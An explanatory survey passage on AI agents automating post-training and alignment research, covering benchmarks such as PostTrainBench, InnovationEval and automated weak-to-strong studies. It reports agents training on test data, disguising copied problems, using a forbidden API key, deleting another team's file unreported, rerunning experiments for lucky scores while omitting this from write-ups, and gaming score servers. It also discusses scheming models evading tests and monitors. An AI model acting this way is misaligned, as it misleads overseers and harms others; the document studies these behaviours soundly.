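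One likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, and no doctors took part in the comparison without the rubric. Doctors might value completeness more than the panel did, but they would be unlikely to want less accurate answers.

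### More judges, fresh labels and a held-back check

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of 92% for one judge. Adding eight other models, including weaker ones with different errors, raised the number of effective judges to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%.

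*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' judgments were so correlated that the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 6.5 points lower than its best member.

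Fresh human labels don't share the models' errors, but they are expensive. At GDPval's rates, expert review of 50 pieces of work would take about 91 hours and cost $4,300, which a team could afford occasionally but not on every turn. Combining human labels with a judge can reduce the number needed, but Kohli also reports a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction for the judge's bias can reduce it by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Laboratories testing their best models are often in that position. In that case, confirming a ten-point arena lead, which takes 9,500 votes with human labels alone, would still take at least 4,750.

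The labels also have to come from the model's latest answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was much more accurate about new credits at the start of training than at the end, so a check made before training would have overstated its accuracy.

A cheaper safeguard is to keep a second judge out of training and use it only as a check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A difference in leniency alone would keep the gap between their scores constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, this check would have shown when to stop, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

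The gap won't widen if both judges reward the same fault. In the Scale AI experiment, the held-back panel's scores showed the loss of quality only when it judged without the rubric, so the final check needs different instructions as well as a different model. The loop also can't use the final check's score to make decisions. If an agent sees that score on every turn and keeps whatever raises it, the score becomes part of the target, and the team needs another judge for the final check.

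## How do agents fare on post-training research?

Agents can post-train a small model for one narrow skill, and they got much better at it during 2026. They have not yet invented a post-training method that rivals a good human one. People also have to check the results closely, because some of the gains agents report come from lucky runs or training on the test questions.

### Ten hours to improve a small model

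*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives an agent a pretrained model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score. Its 28 tasks pair each of four models (up to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks. The agents start with no training code or data. They may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model reviews each run, and any run it flags for cheating gets the pretrained model's original score.

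In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 4B to solve the programming problems in HumanEval. Before this training, Gemma solved none of 20 sampled problems. The agent chose a public set of coding examples, wrote a filter to remove any that contained HumanEval's function names, and started training on 203,178 examples. The training was too slow and timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. It used its last 48 minutes to train on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model usage.

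The overall score weights the benchmarks so that each accounts for an equal share of the gap between the base models and their developers' post-trained versions. The base models score 7.5% and the post-trained versions score 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, which closes 36% of that gap. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, without further training, gives 18.1%.

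Scores had risen a lot by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, a team of agents running on GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software tools) | Exact match | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Exact match | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
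| HumanEval (programming) | Test programs | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Exact match | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | Model judge | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | Model judge | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Exact match | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
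| Weighted average | | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Much of the early progress came from models learning to answer in the required format. BFCL, which mainly tests whether a model can write a tool request in exactly the right form, accounted for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain over the untrained models. GPQA accounted for another quarter, but the score reached, 25.5%, is about what guessing would get on its multiple-choice questions. The untrained models scored below chance because they often failed to answer in the expected form. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, but thought that getting near 50% would take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods.

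The agents' models and the official versions can't be compared like for like, because the official developers used thousands of GPU-hours to train models that have to chat, write code, use many languages and behave safely, whereas each agent prepares a model for one test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max took Gemma to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's version, but the skill BFCL tests was only part of what Google was aiming for.

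### Cheating on the test

Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March and also the most contamination flags, with 12 in 84 runs. The reviewing model raised 23 flags across the agents in that audit, none of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times and explained in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the OpenAI key it had for the evaluation to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context, the text a model can process at one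 time.

Other cases are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model got wrong and generated training data to fix those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. But people do much the same with a validation set, and one of the systems that outside researchers built to improve on PostTrainBench deliberately includes a similar step.

### Better tools for the agent

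AutoTrainess gives an agent ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and logging. After each training run, the agent reads 15 random evaluation examples with their correct answers, classifies the failures and uses them to plan the next run. The agent also has to filter out leaked test data.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these procedures raised GPT-5.4's PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9%. The plain agent's score varies by more than that between papers, from 19.0% in *TrainExplorer* and 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' paper to 23.2% in *AutoTrainess*. Repeated runs of the plain agent had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a single gain of 3.7 points could easily be luck. But Yu and colleagues also found gains of 3.6 points with different agent software and 7.5 points with another model. If all the scores have that standard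 deviation, the average of the three gains is about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence that the procedures help.

It is less clear which procedures matter. On one of the four base models, removing only the training procedures cut the score from 32.6% to 20.2%, well below the 26.7% scored by an agent with no procedures at all. Either the remaining procedures depend on the training procedures, or a single set of runs is too noisy for this comparison.

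*TrainExplorer* addresses agents' tendency to stick with the first approach they try. In Rank and colleagues' runs, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers, and only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning. TrainExplorer lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time so that the agents can tell what caused a change in the score. It scored 7.3 points higher than the ordinary Claude Code agent with the same underlying model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead aims to train the agent's own model on a large supply of post-training tasks.

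### Inventing a new method

PostTrainBench can reward an agent for applying a known recipe well, and so can post-training work inside a laboratory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, choose GPUs and run the post-training script, none of which requires a new method.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires agents to develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline, without internet access. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 300 times the limit for one PostTrainBench task. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, published in a recent paper that neither agent had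 seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the task's scope. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the in-scope gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

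Both agents reported more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training and kept the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person has to check every result.

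Epoch also ran newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model, apparently by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its account of its work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, so the agents had trouble both finding an idea and implementing it.

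Fable 5.1's failure is the most instructive of these. SDPO works, so the negative results must have come from a bug, poor settings or noise. An agent that can't tell a bad idea from a bad implementation will discard good ideas and log them as failures.

SDPO is a demanding standard, though, because it was chosen after it had succeeded, and many human projects of that size produce nothing worth publishing. Nobody gave a human team the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours, so the 15% does not show how an agent compares with a typical researcher. The figure also comes from a single task.

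### Good programs that the agent can't pick out

An agent with weak feedback may find a good solution without recognizing it. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classification tasks with few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Agents wrote and refined whole training programs for six datasets, each with two amounts of labeled data. Their feedback was either accuracy on a small set of held-back labels, which is noisy, or statistics about a program's predictions that need no labels.

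The best agent-written program beat the best human-designed method in 8 of the 12 settings. The largest lead was on images of diseased eyes, where it scored 72.5% against 50.7%. But Lin and colleagues picked the best programs by their test-set scores, which nobody would have in practice. When they picked by the agent's own label-free feedback instead, performance fell by as much as 47%. That feedback was sometimes negatively correlated with accuracy. Chance variation in test scores is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

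In settings like these, a better way to choose among finished programs could help more than a better agent. Lin and colleagues found that when label-free statistics fail, setting aside some of the scarce labels to choose between programs can work better than using every label for training. They released 16,977 programs so that others can study how to choose among them without repeating over 10,000 GPU-hours of work.

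### Does a more elaborate search help?

*Autoresearch* builds only on its latest best version, while some other systems maintain several lines of work at once and return to older versions when one stalls. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared *autoresearch* with five other agents on 18 machine-learning tasks in areas such as fairness, privacy and continual learning. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and had 100 steps per run. They saw only validation scores, and the final version each produced was tested once on held-out data.

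*autoresearch*, the simple approach, did almost as well as the best elaborate one. It improved on the starting code by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a branching tree of versions in four stages, averaged 0.193. The agent with the most theoretically principled tree search came last. Neither the cost of a run nor the variety of its solutions was significantly associated with the result.

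Broader search seems to help when improvements are rare. Zou and colleagues found that *autoresearch* did well where small edits often raised the score and stalled where most edits failed. They then built an agent that starts out greedy and branches out once it stops improving, and it beat the other six agents. They based the idea on results from the same benchmark, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

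### How often do agents cheat?

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

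Gray Swan's definition covers more than tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a research loop. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each turn, it would cheat at least once in about 55% of 100-turn loops, and because cheating tends to raise the score, the loop would tend to keep the cheat. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also doesn't rule out subtler habits, such as rerunning an experiment until it gives a good number.

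The cheating rate also depends on what an agent has seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. The shared log that helped specialist agents avoid one another's mistakes in Parameter Golf could therefore also spread cheats. A team may need to delete rejected cheats from the log instead of marking them as rejected.

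### Noise, difficulty or ability?

A disappointing score can come from a noisy target, a hard problem or a weak agent. More measurement helps with noise, more time or compute may help with a hard problem, and a weak agent needs a better model or better tools.

AgentSSL provides the clearest evidence that noise limited the agents' results, because good programs existed and the feedback failed to identify them. In InnovationEval, luck raised the agents' reported scores, so it can't explain why the corrected scores were so low. It may still have hidden real improvements while the agents worked.

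Early scores on PostTrainBench were low in good part because the agents were weak. Scores for Anthropic's models rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 and 32.9% with Opus 4.8, while the tasks, time limit and scoring stayed the same. Some of that rise could come from newer models having memorized more about the benchmarks. InnovationEval also suggests that weak agents were part of the problem, because agents given a known method did not have to invent anything and still fell short.

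Difficulty is the hardest of the three to isolate. On AIME, GPT-5.6 Sol closed only about a fifth of the gap to the official models, less than on creative writing, which a model judge scores. This suggests an answer key doesn't make a task easy. But on a test as short as AIME, an agent can barely detect an improvement from 2% to 5%, so noise may be part of the problem there too. The NanoGPT speedrun is a better comparison because its target is loss. METR's agents mostly tuned settings there as well, so a clear target alone doesn't seem to make agents inventive.

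A cleaner experiment would give agents and human researchers the same post-training problem and compute, and vary the number of repeated training runs each score is based on. It would show that noise was holding the agents back if they did better with more repeats, and that the problem itself was hard if people did no better than the agents. None of these studies included both comparisons.

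## Can alignment research be reduced to a score?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of it is post-training research that aims, for example, to stop a model from lying rather than to help it solve more maths problems. In two experiments in 2026, agents outscored human researchers on alignment problems that came with a score. But some of the most important alignment questions can't be scored, because they are about behavior that nobody can safely observe and grade.

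### Weak-to-strong supervision

Training on human ratings stops working well when a model's output is too complex for people to judge, such as a million lines of code. Nobody can yet study people supervising models much smarter than they are, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) replaced the person with a small model and measured how well it could teach a larger one.

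They first trained the small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling, meaning how well it could do with perfect teaching. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

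$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would score 0. The score is noisy when the gap is small. On 1,000 questions, the student's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is 0.07 in PGR if the gap is 20 points but 0.27 if the gap is 5.

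A student model can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, and the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which chat answers people prefer.

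### Nine agents against two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on a similar chat problem. They had a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion, and the student had to learn which of two chat responses was better. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit.

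Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model usage.

The agents spent more time on the problem than the researchers did. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would spend 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also started with the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

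Several of the agents' ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched the student's internal representation of the text, and scored 0.75. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and scored 0.78.

People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. People also chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring system, and disqualified solutions that relied on cheating, though Clark, in *Import AI 454*, calls proposing directions their only meaningful role.

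### New tasks and a production model

The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because unlimited submissions let the agents use the test set to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by chance, and used it to train the next generation. Tests on other data are therefore better evidence than the original score.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to judging whether maths answers and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not change the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

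The maths results show that both methods do more than exploit lucky seeds or quirks of the chat data, but the coding results show that a method can still depend on the task. The second method relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths. Both tests used the same teacher and student, so they don't show whether the methods work on other models.

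The researchers tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the result provides little evidence about whether the 0.97 method would work in production. Anthropic's summary instead describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description.

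The label-correcting method also needs the student's judgments to be informative before training. Sonnet 4's were too weak when it had to answer with a single letter, A or B. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting it reason first would help, but they hadn't tried it. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the test can't show which mattered most.

### High scores without weak supervision

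The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents worked out the correct answers to some test questions by watching how their score changed. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

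PGR doesn't distinguish shortcuts from real solutions, because it measures how accurate the student becomes, not whether the teacher's labels made it accurate. Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts either, because the patterns that the agents exploited in the maths and coding data also held in the harder test sets.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of research. A limit that strict would remove most of the feedback that a research loop depends on.

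### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on reducing ten kinds of bad behavior. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or training examples copied from a stronger model, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code before it ran.

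Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method makes no improvement on even one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

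| Failure | Behavior | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model used to retest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2.0× |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.0× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
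| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the answer | 60% | 2.0× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2.0× |
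| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2.0× |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. The 85% averages the best of many attempts in each of several runs, while the 20% averages six people's single attempts. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human method, which implies that the human method closed about 68% of the gap.

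The human researchers also never saw a score. Because the score is a geometric mean, one badly chosen setting can reduce a good idea's score to zero, and an agent would see the zero and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't consider this a direct comparison between the humans and the agents. The experiment is better evidence for the value of making many attempts than for the quality of the agents' ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

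Human ideas didn't help as starting points, either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea in each of 30 new runs, and these runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of runs began with a review of the published literature, so the agents were still building on human work.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and none of the cheats became a reported result. People prompted the monitor, but it ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could miss the same problems they would.

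### Does passing a withheld test show that the cause is gone?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method improved on the original model for all ten failures. They then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model stages difficult conversations and looks for bad behavior. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains on the withheld benchmarks also held when they used the same methods to train larger models.

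The methods therefore changed behavior beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. Variety among those benchmarks seems to matter, because optimizing only one did not produce a result that generalized.

These tests don't show why the behavior changed. A model that passes a deception test may have lost its tendency to deceive, or it may have learned to be honest in situations that resemble tests, in which case it could pass every test and still lie elsewhere. The difference matters less for jailbreaks, where the harmful answer is itself the problem.

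In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the worry that researchers who keep changing a model until a test no longer finds a problem may only have hidden it (see "Detection but not cure"). In one experiment he cites, training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it.

Carlsmith doesn't think this always happens, and distinguishes training against a test from using it only as a check. By that standard, the Petri results for the ten failures are fairly good evidence, because nobody used Petri to choose those methods.

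The Petri score is weaker evidence in another experiment from the same study, because this time the agent was optimising that score directly. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The score would probably have risen whether the training fixed the underlying problem or only hid it, although Chen and colleagues did block one way of hiding it by rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being tested.

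Researchers could also give the model extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks and then test it again. If the bad behavior returned, the first round of training had probably suppressed it without removing the cause. Chen and colleagues did not run that test. Rare failures would still be hard to find. If a model deceives people in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

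### Questions without a score

Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. Some research can be judged by a number, such as pretraining loss. Much alignment research is what Carlsmith calls normal science, which people evaluate by asking whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory fits the data. But some alignment questions are conceptual, which means that people can only think and argue about them, because neither experiments nor proofs can settle them before someone has to act on the answer.

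Many questions in alignment research are about future systems. One is whether an AI capable of taking control from humans would do so if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify".

PGR has a related limit, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, which nobody has for tasks beyond human ability. A team could still train a superhuman student with a human teacher but couldn't calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered. Burns and colleagues also warn that today's students may have an unfair advantage, because their pretraining text already contains many examples of human-level work.

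Hidden intentions are hard to score because a model that was scheming, or secretly working toward its own goals, could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Its results would then look the same as a trustworthy model's, however many tests people ran. Tools that examine a model's internal workings could help, but Carlsmith notes that a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool those too.

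Even when every study has a clear result, someone must decide what the results mean together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were would be about one in ten million. But if they all relied on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were misleading could be 5%. Running more studies based on the same theory would not reduce that risk.

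Errors in this kind of judgment are also harder to correct than errors in capability research. Researchers who are wrong about pretraining usually waste a training run and can try again, but wrongly judging a model to be safe could lead a developer to release a dangerous one.

### How far can measurable problems carry the rest?

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment questions have no score, but argues that research on measurable problems can make those questions much easier to answer. Researchers can test ways of judging difficult work in cases where they already know the answer. For example, they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Or they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help.

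Researchers can also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If its skills carry over reliably, that is some evidence that they will carry over to problems too hard for people to check. Wen and colleagues have a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision, which people could use to train agents to evaluate research that has no score.

Carlsmith thinks people only need to build an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which could then help them solve the remaining conceptual problems. Building one may not require major conceptual advances, just as building an AI physicist may not require new physics.

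Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that a model's skills will carry over from problems people can check to problems they can't. To know that they do, people must either judge the model's work on the harder problems or understand generalization well enough to predict the result. Carlsmith's proposed experiments could improve that understanding, but a pattern that holds for every problem people can check might not hold for those they can't. The label-correcting method worked on small models but gave no detectable gain on Sonnet 4, and the researchers learned this only because they could also score Sonnet 4.

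## Who can judge research that has no score?

The people best placed to judge a study that has no score are often those who have already worked on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and call it a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

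The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether researchers can control a chatbot's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The second was about the need for a detector that signals when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for GPUs. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

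The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and the team found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results.

The agents judged poorly when early results were disappointing. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments, and then argued that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

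The agents also had AI reviewers. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the authors later found. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so these results don't show that the reviewer can recognize good research.

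### Was the scaffold to blame?

Cong Lu helped create the AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. In *AI isn't ready to research itself*, a *Nature* news story from August 2026, Lu says the team gave its agents too few guardrails, and that a stricter scaffold would easily fix some of the problems. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, said that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

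Some evidence supports this. A bug in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold, caused 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context at each restart. The team had also set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but a second agent could waive it. A stricter scaffold could enforce that minimum, as well as the nine-page limit that both papers exceeded.

However, Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same failures when they reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. It is much harder to write a rule for choosing which failed idea deserves a better experiment than one requiring an agent to explore for two days.

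Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and one member of the core team is a coauthor of the detector paper. The team also says some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Even so, the scores were low enough that a somewhat more generous grader would still have rejected both papers.

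### Reading the paper or checking the work

Few projects can have their work judged by authors who have spent months on the same question, so many rely on automatic reviewers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what such a reviewer misses. In their set-up, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone. Agents that could also read the paper's code, logs and results wrote three more reviews of each one. Finally, the researchers inspected every paper and its files themselves, and the last three columns of the table show what they found.

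| Agent | Score from the paper alone (out of 10) | Score with code and logs | Papers that don't match their files | Papers with false references | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission (which scored 5.42) to ICLR, another leading conference. But nearly a third of them reported results or methods that didn't match the files. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

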